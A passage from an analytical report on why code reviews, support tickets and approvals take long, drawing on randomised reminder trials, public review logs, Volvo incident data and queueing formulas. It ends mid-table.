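Maddila and colleagues may have overestimated Nudge's effect because they randomised individual pull requests, whereas Meta randomised clusters of engineers. At Microsoft, a developer could have one pull request with a reminder and another without. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that responding to a reminder means delaying other work, which may include another pull request. If any of those delayed pull requests were in the comparison group, Nudge would have made that group slower.

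The groups may also have differed in how active their pull requests were. All 4,383 pull requests in the full version's group received a reminder, although that version doesn't send one while a pull request is active. Maddila and colleagues don't explain what they did with overdue pull requests that stayed active, or whether they also required inactivity in the comparison group.

The averages are also surprisingly low. Of the 8,500 pull requests with reminders, 1,570 stayed open for more than a week afterwards. If a week means 168 hours, those cases alone add at least 31 hours to the overall average of 94.6, so the reminders must have come no more than 64 hours after creation on average. But Nudge waits until a pull request outlasts its predicted time, and the pull requests used to test the model took 108 hours on average. The trial's repositories may have been faster, but the paper doesn't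 establish whether they were.

Even if the true effect was smaller, reviewing and revising can't plausibly account for a difference of 119.5 hours. Maddila and colleagues assume that reminders make people do the work sooner without reducing the amount of work, though they did not measure reading time. If they are right, at least 61% of the average overdue pull request's time was avoidable waiting. Meta's trial of named reviewers gave a much lower minimum, 11.6%, but the 61% includes waiting for authors as well as for reviewers.

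In 2021, Microsoft extended Nudge to 8,000 repositories, where it sent reminders on 210,000 pull requests. About 84% of those pull requests closed within a week of the reminder. Microsoft had no comparison group this time, so we don't know how many would have closed anyway.

### A day or a week

*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* compares the response times that companies and open-source projects expect. Google, Meta, Microsoft and AMD all expect responses in about 24 hours, although Google counts working hours. The software company Palantir asks for reviews within hours rather than days. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, generally allow more time.

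| Project | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Blender (3D graphics software) | Reviewers should reply within 3 working days |
| Mozilla | Reviewers should try to answer in a couple of days, or at least within a week |
| Linux kernel | A response may take more than a week at busy times; authors should wait at least a week before asking for one |
| LLVM (tools for building compilers) | Authors should wait a week before reminding reviewers |
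| FreeBSD (operating system) | Authors should leave a week between reminders |

The week in the Linux and LLVM guidance is how long authors should wait before sending a reminder, whereas Google's norm is for how soon reviewers should respond, so the week isn't directly comparable with the companies' 24 hours. A Linux reviewer may well answer on the first day. But under the guidance, an author whose request has gone unnoticed should wait a week before sending a reminder, while Nudge can send one after a day without activity.

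The usual wait for a reviewer can be much shorter than the norm allows. Google's reviewers have 24 hours to respond, but the median time to first feedback was about 5 hours even for very large changes.

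## Public review logs: waiting before the first response and after approval

Many open-source projects review code in public, so outside researchers can download the timestamps. These show that changes can wait for hours both before anyone responds and after a reviewer approves them. They don't show when a reviewer starts reading.

Kudrjavets and colleagues collected 569,914 reviews from projects that use the review systems Gerrit or Phabricator (the system behind Meta's diffs). They kept the 350,043 in which someone other than the author accepted the change and the change later reached the codebase. This excludes requests that reviewers rejected or ignored, which probably include some of the longest waits. The Gerrit reviews date from 2013 to 2015 and the Phabricator reviews from 2012 to 2021.

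The times below are medians, apparently in calendar hours, and all run from submission.

| Project | System | First response | Acceptance | Merge | Median share of time after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse (programming tools) | Gerrit | 16.2 h | 25.5 h | 36.6 h | 0.09% |
| GerritHub (a collection of projects) | Gerrit | 2.9 h | 14.2 h | 20.9 h | 0.63% |
| LibreOffice (office software) | Gerrit | 15.8 h | 20.8 h | 21.3 h | 0.01% |
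| OpenStack (cloud software) | Gerrit | 4.3 h | 52.8 h | 62.2 h | 1% |
| Blender | Phabricator | 8.4 h | 19.9 h | 63.2 h | 29% |
| FreeBSD | Phabricator | 4.4 h | 9.6 h | 58.3 h | 63% |
| LLVM | Phabricator | 5.5 h | 23.5 h | 69.6 h | 32% |
| Mozilla | Phabricator | 5.5 h | 14.3 h | 46.5 h | 48% |

The last column is the median of the shares calculated for each review. Dividing the medians instead would put LLVM's share at 66%, about twice the correct figure.

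### Waiting after the decision

The gap between acceptance and merging matters to developers because they can't use a change until it is in the codebase, though this gap is not part of the approval delay. When *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* asked which interval was most important to shorten, 49% of respondents chose the time to merge, 29% the time to first response and 18% the time to acceptance.

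Kudrjavets and colleagues estimate that closing the gap between approval and merging could speed up Phabricator reviews by 29% to 63%, the lowest and highest of the four projects' median shares. The gap exists mainly because Phabricator requires the author, or someone else with permission, to start the merge by hand. Gerrit by default merges a change automatically once it has the necessary approval, usually within minutes. OpenStack took longer because, for part of the period, changes had to pass a test build before merging.

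Saving the full 29% to 63% would require merging every change the moment a reviewer accepts it, but some authors are still working on their changes then. At Mozilla, authors updated 46% of accepted changes before merging, mostly to improve the code or resolve conflicts with other people's changes. Merging these automatically would have put the older version into the codebase or required another review round. Between 42% and 59% of changes, depending on the project, had no recorded human activity between acceptance and merging, but their authors may have been testing them elsewhere.

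The three Gerrit projects other than OpenStack took a median of 21 to 37 hours to merge a change, compared with 46 to 70 for the Phabricator projects. Acceptance took about as long in both groups, so automatic merging doesn't seem to just make reviewers more cautious and move the delay to before acceptance. Gerrit's overall median is 49 hours, only 3 hours shorter than Phabricator's, but 82% of the Gerrit reviews come from OpenStack, which requires approval from two core reviewers. The comparison between projects supports automatic merging, though the projects differ in many other ways.

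### Who can merge an approved change

After approval, authors with merge permission can merge their own changes, but many contributors don't have it. *Encouraging Reviewers to Merge on Behalf of PR Authors without commit access*, a discussion among LLVM developers, describes a "stand off" in which authors may not know that they can ask for help and reviewers may not know who needs it. LLVM's reviewers traditionally leave merging to authors in case the authors have more work to do. In *Duty after a revision is accepted*, Reames (2021) told a newcomer that reviewers generally assume authors can merge their own changes, because LLVM gives so many people merge permission.

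The developer who started the discussion proposed labelling requests from authors who can't merge, and later suggested an automatic comment after approval. Others wanted authors to have the final say. An author may want to be at their desk in case the merge breaks something, or to test the change in another product first.

Reviewers also complained about having to return to an approved change after its automated tests finished. *Enable GitHub "auto-merge" feature*, another LLVM proposal, would let them click the merge button early and have GitHub merge the change when the tests pass. One developer worried that a newcomer might then add a bad fix while the reviewer was asleep. Another pointed out that GitHub cancels the automatic merge if someone without write access changes the code.

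Automation can also replace the wait for a person with a wait for a machine. In the main repository of the Rust programming language, a change enters a queue once a reviewer approves it, and a bot tests and merges the queued changes in turn. According to a contributor to the LLVM discussion, each test run takes about two hours, which allows only 12 merges a day. Rust's developers therefore bundle low-risk changes.

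In *Sunsetting “Check-in Needed”*, VanderMeulen (2021) announced that Mozilla reviewers would be responsible for submitting patches (proposed changes) for merging once they were satisfied with them. A bot would remind both author and reviewer if an approved patch was still unmerged after two weeks. According to Mozilla's contributor guide, to get a patch merged, authors without merge rights should ask their reviewer or mentor.

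### Why the first response is an upper bound

If a reviewer opens a change W hours after submission and reads for R hours before commenting, the log records a first response after W + R hours. The initial wait therefore can't be longer than the time to first response, but it can be much shorter. The 2% of late responses that came with an explanation don't help to separate W from R. Kudrjavets and colleagues note that a reviewer who started late may still have done the review very efficiently. They also inspected 100 reviews each from Eclipse and LibreOffice but could not explain why first responses took so much longer there than in the other projects.

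The bound is tighter for slow responses. Suppose a reviewer reads for half an hour, roughly the average total per change at Google. If the response came after 5.5 hours, the median at Mozilla, 5 hours (91%) of that time would be waiting. If it came after 45 minutes, only 15 minutes (33%) would be waiting.

FreeBSD's logs also suggest that reading is a small part of the time to first response. *Is Kernel Code Different From Non-Kernel Code?* (2022) found that changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, got a first response after a median of 4.6 hours, compared with 4.2 for other code. Acceptance took 11.7 hours, compared with 7.7. Kernel code is probably harder to review. If so, the difficulty had little effect on how soon reviewers responded and a larger effect on how long the rest of the process took.

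A revised change may have to wait for a reviewer again, so total waiting time can exceed the time to first response. Means, unlike medians, add up across stages, so dividing the mean time to first response by the mean time to acceptance gives the share of total hours that came before the first response. This share was 18% for OpenStack, 33% for LLVM, 52% for Mozilla and 63% for LibreOffice, and it exceeded half in only three of the eight projects. In the other five, waiting could make up most of the time to acceptance only if changes also waited in later rounds. A few very slow reviews may have a large effect on these shares.

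Later rounds matter at Mozilla too. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* fitted a statistical model to about 66,000 Firefox changes. The model explained only about a third of the variation in time to acceptance, and 79% of that explained variation came from the number of versions an author uploaded and the number of comments. The logs don't show how much of the time in later rounds went to authors and how much to waiting.

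When a bot responds first, the recorded time to first response is shorter than the wait for a person. Kudrjavets and colleagues excluded bots, but newer datasets may not. *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) reports median first responses to pull requests of 34 minutes for bots and 15.6 hours for people. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports even faster responses from AI reviewers, with medians of 1.2 and 4.7 minutes in its two groups of pull requests. Merge times can also mislead. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 58% of merged agent-written pull requests merged within six minutes, but the records don't show whether a person decided to merge them.

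### Load, size and company in WebKit

*The Influence of Non-technical Factors on Code Review* (Baysal, Kononenko and colleagues, 2013) analysed 10,012 WebKit patches from 2011 and 2012. WebKit is the browser engine in Apple's Safari and, at the time of the study, Google's Chrome. The study measured the time from a request for review to the reviewer's acceptance or rejection of that version of the patch. This includes waiting in the queue and active review, but not the author's work on the next version. The study had no way to record when the reviewer started.

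The median was 76 minutes before the final filtering, when Baysal and colleagues removed the slowest 5% of reviews, which had taken more than five days, and reviews by the least active reviewers.

| Factor | Median response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in the reviewer's queue | 0 or 1: 63 min | 4 to 11: 158 min |
| Reviewer's previous reviews | Fewest: 84 min | Most: 57 min |
| Author's previous patches | Fewest: 102 min | Most: 48 min |
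| Average patch size (accepted patches) | 4 lines: 39 min | 432 lines: 64 min |
| Author's company (patches accepted by Apple reviewers) | Apple: 25 min | Google: 73 min |

Reviewers with two or three patches in their queue took a median of 90 minutes. A longer queue may lengthen the wait, but a reviewer who is slow for some other reason will also accumulate more unfinished reviews. WebKit didn't formally assign reviewers, so Baysal and colleagues reconstructed each reviewer's queue from the patches that person eventually reviewed. Some reviewers may not have known that a patch was in their queue.

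Reviewers with the longest queues also had a higher median acceptance rate, 100% compared with 84% for those with the shortest queues. Baysal and colleagues suggest that reviewers with less to do are more thorough. If so, busy reviewers spend less time reading each patch, and their slower responses are due to patches waiting in the queue.

The largest quarter of WebKit patches were over 100 times the size of the smallest but took only 25 minutes longer to accept. Either reading was a small part of the response time or reviewers skimmed the large patches. Reviewers may also have skimmed large changes in the Gerrit and Phabricator data, where the share they accepted in their first response fell as changes grew but rose again above about 180 lines. Large WebKit patches also went through more versions, with a median of three for the largest quarter and one for the smaller half, so their total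 delay grew by more than 25 minutes.

Apple's reviewers also took longer to reject Google's patches than Apple's own, with a median of 283 minutes compared with 60. The difference may have causes other than commercial rivalry. Apple's WebKit developers worked in one building and probably knew more about one another's work, and they may have put patches for their own product deadlines first. Google's reviewers accepted patches from either company in 42 to 45 minutes, with no significant difference.

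Together, the factors explained only about 1% of the variation in response time, so the 95-minute difference between short and long queues is a poor predictor of how long any one patch will wait for a response.

The queue result also wasn't clearly replicated in Blink, which Google split off from WebKit in 2013. *Investigating technical and non-technical factors influencing modern code review* (Baysal, Kononenko and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect of queue length there (p = 0.086). Blink's most active reviewer, who handled 1,392 patches, had a median of 91 minutes, compared with 42 for the next most active group. The difference may be a sign of overload, but it comes from only one reviewer.

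### Volunteers and paid reviewers

The reviewers in public logs may be paid employees rather than volunteers. Apple and Google employees did 93% of WebKit's reviews, so its fast responses are mostly evidence about paid reviewers. Mozilla has both employees and volunteers. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* found that reviewers accepted changes by Mozilla staff about 6.5 hours sooner than other people's, after accounting for factors such as size. Because this result compares groups of authors, it doesn't show how paid and volunteer reviewers differ. Mozilla developers said they review outsiders' code more rigorously, partly because an outsider may not be around to fix it later.

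The Mozilla study also found that requests to a group were accepted about 3.5 hours sooner than requests to individuals, though this difference explained a negligible part of the variation in acceptance time. At Meta, adding a named reviewer to a team request shortened reviews by 11.6%. Meta's result comes from a randomised trial. Developers at Mozilla often chose whom to ask, so the Mozilla result is weaker evidence of how a change in company policy would affect delays. It still suggests that group requests need not be slow. Some Mozilla teams remove the group request once a member takes the review, which makes clear who is responsible.

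People in volunteer projects often respond quickly without an employer's deadline. LLVM's guidance tells authors to wait a week before sending a reminder, but its median first response took 5.5 hours. *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2023) followed the four Phabricator projects for an average of seven years. Review times stayed about the same or fell slightly in three of them and had no clear trend in Blender, even though the projects' code grew by 3% to 17% a year.

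Public review logs can't show how long a company's reviewers would take. An employer can assign reviewers, reserve time for reviews and set a deadline, while a volunteer may have only evenings free. The delay after approval may also have a different cause in companies, which tend to run more automated checks before merging. But the working week affects some public projects too. At Mozilla, changes submitted on a Friday took about 15 hours longer to get accepted, after accounting for the other factors in the model.

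## Ticketing systems: waiting and handling in incident and approval records

Analysts can learn more about waiting from ticketing systems than from code review logs, because support staff mark each ticket as queued, in progress or waiting for someone else. The system records when each status changes, so analysts can work out how long a ticket spent in each one. But the time "in progress" can include hours when nobody is working on the ticket, such as overnight.

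### From status changes to a time split

Suppose a ticket enters a team's queue at 9:00. A technician marks it as in progress at 11:00, asks the user a question at 11:30, gets an answer at 15:30 and fixes the fault at 16:00. The ticket has spent two hours in the queue, four hours waiting for the user and one hour in progress.

To separate waiting from work, a log needs three times for each activity: when it became possible, when someone started it and when they finished. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) defines waiting time as the gap between the first two and processing time as the gap between the last two. Information systems do not always record the start (Fracca, de Leoni and colleagues, *Estimating Activity Start Timestamps in the Presence of Waiting Times via Process Simulation*). Logs without start times do not show how much of the delay was waiting, and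 ordinary code review logs have the same limitation.

When a log has only one timestamp per event, analysts can estimate how long each status lasted by assuming it continued until the next change. These estimates are accurate only if staff updated the ticket promptly.

### Volvo's incident tickets

In 2013, Volvo IT Belgium supplied a log from its support system for an annual contest in process mining, the analysis of event logs to find out how work proceeds. *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*, by the organisers van Dongen, Weber and colleagues, reports that the log covers 7,554 incidents (disruptions to a computer service, such as outages) and 65,533 events. Nearly all of these incidents closed in May 2012. *BPI Challenge 2013*, by Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and Blevi, found that incidents stayed open for a median of 7.6 days and a mean of 12.1, in calendar time.

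One contest entry, by vanden Broucke, Vanthienen and Baesens, in *Third International Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC'13)*, gives the mean length of each status and how often it occurred. Multiplying the two gives the total time in each status. The entry labels the means as hours, but they must be days, because reading them as days gives a total of 12.1 days per incident, the same as the mean above.

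| Status | Who has to act | Days per incident | Share of all time | Share of time before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued or Assigned | Support team | 2.3 | 19% | 29% |
| In Progress | Support team | 1.8 | 15% | 22% |
| Wait-User | User who reported the incident | 2.6 | 21% | 32% |
| Other Wait statuses | Mostly customers, vendors and other outside parties | 1.5 | 12% | 18% |
| Resolved | User, who should confirm the fix | 3.8 | 31% | n/a |
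| In Call or Closed | Nobody | 0.2 | 1% | n/a |

In *Process Mining-based Understanding and Analysis of Volvo IT's Incident and Problem Management Processes*, Kang, Kang and colleagues describe an incident as Queued when one team has passed it to another that has not yet accepted it. It is Assigned once a team has acknowledged it, and In Progress when someone is supposed to be working on it.

Tickets spend 78% of the time before a fix in statuses other than In Progress, so waiting takes up most of that time if it includes waiting for anyone. But only the 29% spent in Queued or Assigned corresponds to queue waiting time. Wait-User is more like author time in code review, because the ticket is back with the person who raised it.

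These are shares of the total time, which long incidents dominate, so a typical incident may look quite different. Van den Spiegel and colleagues found about 1,700 cases in which support staff started work at once and fixed the fault while the user was still on the phone, in 38 minutes on average. The log shows no waiting in these cases, though some users may have waited for someone to answer.

### Idle time under the wrong status

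Even the 29% may be too high. In *Process Mining in Information Technology Incident Management*, Bautista, Akbar and colleagues noticed that 255 incidents lasted more than 50 days and seemed to spend most of that time Queued. They suspect that staff had fixed the faults but not recorded the fixes.

Based on the durations that Van den Spiegel and colleagues report, those 255 incidents lasted at least 21,800 days in total. If they spent more than half of that time in the queue, these 3% of incidents account for at least 87% of all Queued time. The other incidents then averaged at most 5.5 hours each in that status. Without the suspicious queue time, the support team's queue would fall from 29% to 13% of the time before a fix.

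Bautista and colleagues count In Progress as productive time, but it can include waiting because it also covers nights and weekends. If a technician opens a ticket at 16:00 and finishes it at 10:00 the next day, the log shows 18 hours in progress, of which perhaps two were work.

Time In Progress adds up to about 319,000 hours, or 189 hours for each of the 1,688 people that Bautista and colleagues could distinguish in the log. The true number of people may be higher, because the log doesn't distinguish people with the same first name in the same country. But 189 hours is more than a month of full-time work, and many of these people belong to specialist teams whose main job is something else, so much of the time In Progress was probably waiting. Bautista and colleagues' estimate that fewer transfers between teams could save 10,600 hours of staff time a month is therefore probably much too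 high.

If only a tenth of the time In Progress was real work, waiting for the support team would make up 48% of the time before a fix, or 37% without the suspicious queue time. So even with this generous assumption about idle time, we can't conclude from the Volvo log that waiting for the support team made up most of the delay.

### When "waiting for user" may not mean that

Wait-User time could also include waiting for the support team. For example, a user might reply at 9:00, but the technician might not notice until 14:00. Staff had a reason to misuse the status, because time in Wait-User didn't count towards the resolution time on which Volvo judged them. If a tenth of Wait-User time was spent waiting for the support team, the 48% above would rise to 51%.

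Volvo asked the contestants whether staff were abusing the Wait-User status. In *BPIC'13*, Dudok and van den Brand estimated Volvo's targets from the times at which an unresolved incident becomes more urgent. About 67% of incidents met the target when all time was counted, and 78% did when they subtracted Wait-User time. The 843 incidents that met the target only after this subtraction had spent longer in Wait-User than other incidents, which Dudok and van den Brand regard as a strong sign of abuse.

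This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an incident could be among the 843 only if its Wait-User time was long enough to bring it under the target. The group would therefore tend to have long Wait-User times even if every technician used the status honestly.

The size of the Wait-User share is also uncertain. Van den Spiegel and colleagues put it at 38% of total duration in one place and at "more than 34%" in another, while the calculation above gives 21%. They may have left out incidents that never had the status, but they don't explain how they chose the base.

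### Fixes that nobody confirmed

Once support staff mark an incident as Resolved, the user is supposed to confirm that the fix works. The ticket then closes within 24 hours. If nobody confirms the fix, the system closes the ticket after seven days.

Dudok and van den Brand found that 3,727 of the 5,573 incidents that went through this step (67%) took more than seven days to close, so probably nobody confirmed them. These make up 49% of all incidents in the log. Each has a recorded duration of at least a week, even if the fix took ten minutes.

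The median of 7.6 days is therefore largely due to the timer. The durations fit this explanation, since only 4% of incidents lasted between two and five days but 33% lasted between five and ten. Seven days for each of the 3,727 incidents comes to about 26,000 days, or 29% of all the time in the log. For most of that time, the incidents were neither waiting for the support team nor being worked on, and the users may have had working computers throughout.

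### Transfers between teams

An incident that moves to another team can wait in another queue, much as a revised code change can wait for its reviewer again. Dudok and van den Brand describe an incident that changed hands 20 times, mostly between the same two teams, and took more than a year to resolve. They suspect that the teams communicated only by reassigning the ticket.

Bautista and colleagues compared incidents that returned to an earlier team with incidents that did not, for the same products. The mean was 466 hours for incidents that returned and 201 hours for those that did not. Time In Progress and time in the queue were both about five times as long for incidents that returned. This doesn't show that the transfers caused the whole delay, because harder faults probably need both more work and more teams.

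vanden Broucke and colleagues found no significant difference, with means of 1.47 days for incidents that went back and forth and 1.35 for the rest. But if these were the mean durations of the two groups, the overall mean would have to lie between them, and it is 12.1 days. They must have compared something else, or made an error. Their comparison of escalated incidents is more plausible: those that reached a second- or third-line team took 20.5 days on average, and the others took 7.2.

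### Five causes of waiting

Lashkevich and colleagues developed a method that divides the time a request waited among five causes. It uses the times at which activities became possible, started and ended, and the name of the person who did each one.

Suppose a purchase request reaches a manager at 10:00 on Monday. She handles such requests in groups of three, and the third in this group arrives at 14:00. From 14:00 to 15:00 she works on a task that arrived before the request, and from 15:00 to 16:00 on an urgent one that arrived after it. The log has no entries from 16:00 until she goes home at 17:00. She starts on the request at 9:00 on Tuesday, 23 hours after it arrived.

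The last column below gives the results for the one real log in the study, which comes from a factory.

| Cause | What the method counts | Manager's request | Factory log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Time until the last item in the group is ready | 4 h | 22% |
| Contention | Time the person spends on items that were ready earlier | 1 h | 4% |
| Priority | Time the person spends on items that became ready later | 1 h | 9% |
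| Off shift | Time outside the person's working hours | 16 h | 57% |
| Outside causes | Whatever remains | 1 h | 8% |

The method checks for batching first, then for contention and priority, then for time off shift. It gives each stretch of time one cause, so the parts add up to the whole wait. For instance, if the third purchase request had arrived on Tuesday, the whole night would count as batching, because the manager would not have started before then even if she had been at work.

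The table lists only direct causes, so removing one can save more time than the table attributes to it. If the manager had been free at 14:00 on Monday, she could have started then, and the request would not have waited overnight. Contention and priority account for only two of the 23 hours, but they helped to cause the 16 hours off shift.

The factory log covers 225 production cases and 4,503 activities by 46 workers or other resources. Waiting made up about 93% of the total time and processing 6.81%. Excluding time off shift, which gives something close to a working-hours measure, waiting would still make up about 85% and processing 14.62%. This is good evidence that waiting can take up most of a process's time, but making parts is very different from approving a request. The step with the most waiting was a quality check, which is more like a review. Waits between one such check and the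 next on the same case totaled 1,101 days, of which 55% was off shift.

Lashkevich and colleagues also tested the method on 32 simulated logs of loan applications, into which they had inserted different combinations of causes. It found every inserted cause but raised 17 false alarms. In eight of these, it misclassified a person with little recorded activity as off shift.

That error matters for approvals because the method infers working hours from when a person starts and finishes activities. A manager who approves requests for ten minutes a week could appear to be off shift for the rest of the week. The method would count meetings and other unlogged work as outside causes of waiting. It also measures only the waits between activities, so it leaves out the wait before the first one, which is the entire wait if a manager's approval is the only recorded step.

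Research on the causes of waiting is at an early stage. Ali, Milani and Dumas (2025) reviewed the methods and found that few cover several causes and that the field lacks empirically validated approaches. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) predicts waits from contention and working hours alone, and leaves batching, priority and outside causes to future work.

### Change, access and purchase approvals

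These studies provide little evidence about approvals themselves. None reports both handling time and elapsed time for real requests to change a system, gain access to one or buy something. The loan applications involve approval, but they are simulated, so they don't show how long real approvals take.

Volvo's log contains two steps that resemble approvals, a team accepting a transferred incident and a user confirming a fix. Incidents stayed Queued for an average of 26 hours at a time, though the 255 very long cases probably account for most of that. The log doesn't record how long a team took to decide whether to accept an incident, or how long a user spent checking a fix, so it can't show what share of either step was waiting.

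At some companies, a committee called a change approval board meets to approve changes to computer systems. If the board meets once a week and requests arrive evenly, a request waits three and a half days on average for the next meeting. That wait would be most of the calendar delay unless the board's work and any revisions by the author together took at least as long. This estimate is based on an assumed schedule, not measurements, and it doesn't apply to access or purchase requests that one manager can approve at any time.

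## Why short reviews have long waits

A request to a change approval board waits for the next meeting even if it is the only item on the agenda. A request can also wait because its reviewer is at work but has other requests to finish first. Either absence or congestion can turn a ten-minute review into a delay of several hours, but the two have different remedies. The calculations below assume a single round of review, so they exclude time the author spends responding to comments.

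### Waiting behind other requests

Suppose one person does nothing but review. Reviews average 10 minutes and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so half take less than 7 minutes and one in ten takes more than 23. Requests arrive at random, so a new one is equally likely in the next minute whether the last came a minute ago or an hour ago. Utilisation, u, is the share of the reviewer's available review time that requests use up. If 4.8 requests arrive per hour, reviewing them takes 48 minutes of each hour, so u is 80%.

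Zukerman (2013), in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*, derives the mean wait in such a queue. With Q for the mean wait and R for the mean review time, it is

Q = u / (1 − u) × R

There is a short way to see why. A new request has to wait for everything already with the reviewer. If that is N requests on average and each needs R minutes, the wait is N × R. This is true even of the review in progress, because exponential variation has the odd property that the expected remaining time is always 10 minutes, however long the review has already taken. N in turn equals the arrival rate, a, times the average time a request spends with the reviewer, including the wait. This result is known as Little's formula. Putting the two together gives

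Q = N × R = a × (Q + R) × R = u × (Q + R)

since a × R is the utilisation. Solving for Q gives the formula above. The last step also shows that Q / (Q + R) = u, so waiting's share of the total delay is the same as the utilisation. In this model, waiting makes up most of the hours of delay whenever utilisation is above 50%.

| Utilisation | Mean wait | Median wait | Waiting's share of all delay |
|---|---|---|---|
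| 50% | 10 min | 0 min | 50% |
| 80% | 40 min | 24 min | 80% |
| 90% | 90 min | 59 min | 90% |
| 95% | 190 min | 128 min | 95% |

The median wait is zero at 50% utilisation because half of the requests find the reviewer free. The other half wait 20 minutes on average. Raising utilisation from 50% to 55% adds about 2 minutes to the mean wait, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 100 minutes, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

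Requests wait 40 minutes, even though the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time, because requests sometimes arrive close together and some reviews run long. The reviewer can't use an idle half-hour in the morning to get through requests that arrive in the afternoon. If a request arrived exactly every 12.5 minutes and each review took exactly 10, none would wait.

### Why uneven reviews make the queue longer

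The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula extends the result to reviews with any pattern of lengths:

Q = [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × R

The three factors are, in order, load, variability and mean review time, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. If review times are exponentially distributed, c is 1, so the variability factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If every review takes exactly 10 minutes, c is 0 and the wait halves, as Modiano also shows in lecture notes for an MIT course. At 80% utilisation, the wait would be 20 minutes instead of 40.

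Variability matters because a new request is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 1 minute and the tenth takes 91. The mean is still 10 minutes, but the long reviews take up 91% of the reviewer's reading time, so a request that arrives while the reviewer is busy will usually come during a long one. Across all requests that arrive during a review, the average wait for that review to end is 41 minutes. At 80% utilisation, the mean wait is 2 hours and 46 minutes, about four times as long as with exponentially distributed review times.

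Arrivals can also be more uneven than the random pattern assumed so far. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses John Kingman's standard approximation, which replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how clustered the arrivals are. If that measure is 4, as it might be when several agents finish tasks at about the same time, the 90-minute wait at 90% utilisation becomes 225 minutes. The approximation is most accurate near full utilisation.

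### Waiting for the reviewer to come back

If a reviewer checks for requests every four hours, a request waits two hours on average, because it is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks. If the review takes 10 minutes, the average delay is 130 minutes, and waiting is 92% of it. When the load is light, the average wait is the same whether the reviewer gets one request a day or one a month.

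Irregular checking makes the wait longer even if the reviewer checks just as often. If half the gaps between checks last one hour and half last seven, the average gap is still four hours. But more requests arrive in the long gaps, so the mean wait rises to 3 hours and 8 minutes.

The same calculation works for office hours. Suppose reviewers are present from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and a request can arrive at any hour of the week. The week has four 16-hour nights and one 64-hour weekend, when nobody is there. A request that arrives during a gap of g hours waits g/2 on average, and the chance of arriving in that gap is g/168. Adding up the five gaps gives

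(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) = 15.2 hours

This average covers only the wait for the office to open, and it includes the 24% of requests that arrive during office hours and don't wait. The weekend accounts for 80% of the total, which helps explain why the day of the week was the best predictor of review time at both Meta and Microsoft. If the reviewer checks the queue only at 9:00 and 13:00 each weekday, the average wait rises to 18.8 hours. The wait is much longer for an agent that works around the clock than for an engineer who submits requests only during office hours.

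A reviewer can be at work and still be absent in this sense. Queueing theorists say that a server is on vacation when it is doing something else. *D/G/1 Queues with Vacations* applies the idea to computer processors that stop serving their main queue to do maintenance or other secondary jobs. Similarly, a reviewer who is writing their own code is on vacation from the queue of pull requests.

If the reviewer always clears the queue before turning to something else, the wait is the ordinary queueing wait plus an extra delay due to the reviewer's absences, called "vacations" in queueing theory. *On the Additional Delay in an M/G/1 Queue with Generalized Vacations* starts from this result, which holds for one server, random arrivals and any pattern of service times. If the reviewer leaves for four hours at a time, the absences add an average of two hours to the wait at any load. Congestion adds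 about 1 minute more at 10% utilisation and 40 minutes at 80%.

### Which source fits code review

Google's developers spent about 8% of their working week reviewing. If they clear the queue whenever they turn to it, the time a review waits behind other reviews can be calculated using a utilisation of 8%. For 10-minute reviews with exponential variation, that time averages 52 seconds.

Google's reviews vary much more than that. The log-normal curve used earlier, with a median of 4 minutes and a mean of about 26, has a c² of about 42, which gives a mean congestion wait of 49 working minutes. But over 90% of this wait comes from the 0.7% of changes that take more than eight hours to review under this curve. Google's published percentiles don't cover reviews this long, and reviewers would probably spread that much work over several sittings. Without those changes, the mean congestion wait is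 about 4 minutes.

Most of the waiting in ordinary code review probably comes from reviewers being away or doing other work. If reviews take up 8% of a reviewer's time and requests arrive at random, 92% of requests arrive when the reviewer isn't reviewing anything else, so the median wait for other reviews to finish is zero. Yet the median time to first feedback at Google was about 5 hours for very large changes, and at Microsoft, where developers reviewed for about four hours a week, approval typically took most of a day.

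Meta's trials fit this explanation. Reminders and named reviewers shortened reviews, as we would expect if reviewers had time for the diffs but hadn't started on them. Congestion may still matter for the busiest reviewers, since an expert could spend half the week on reviews even if the average is 8%.

Even when reviews take up few hours, the wait can be long if the reviewer puts other work first. Zukerman gives a formula for queues in which one type of work has priority but doesn't interrupt a job in progress. Suppose a developer's own tasks take up 80% of working time and average an hour each, while reviews take up 8% and average 10 minutes. Suppose also that both arrive at random and their durations are exponentially distributed.

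| Rule | Mean wait for a review | Mean wait for the developer's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks first | 34 working hours | 4.1 working hours |
| Reviews first | 53 min | 7.4 working hours |

The developer does the same amount of reviewing whether reviews come first or last. Putting reviews last makes them wait most of a working week, because a review can start only when no other task is waiting. Putting them first cuts their wait by 97%, but each of the developer's own tasks then waits about 3.3 hours longer. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they often respond within hours and few finish all their other work before looking at a review.

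More requests add little congestion until utilisation is high. Meta's developers submitted 51% more diffs in a year, and the code in each diff roughly doubled. If a reviewer started at 8% utilisation, the same growth in requests and a doubling of review time would raise it to about 24%. Assuming exponential variation, the mean congestion wait would rise from 52 seconds to about 6 minutes. For a reviewer who started at 30%, utilisation would reach 91% and the mean wait would be more than three hours.

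### A small share can have a large effect

Suppose waiting is 90% of the delay and reading is 10%. Faster reading can save at most 10% of the delay if the wait is due to the reviewer's absence, but it can save more if the wait is due to congestion, because it also shortens the queue.

The table shows the effect of the same change on two reviewers. One is always present, at 90% utilisation. The other receives few requests but checks for them every four hours.

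| | Congested, 10-min reviews | Congested, 5-min reviews | Four-hourly, 10-min reviews | Four-hourly, 5-min reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
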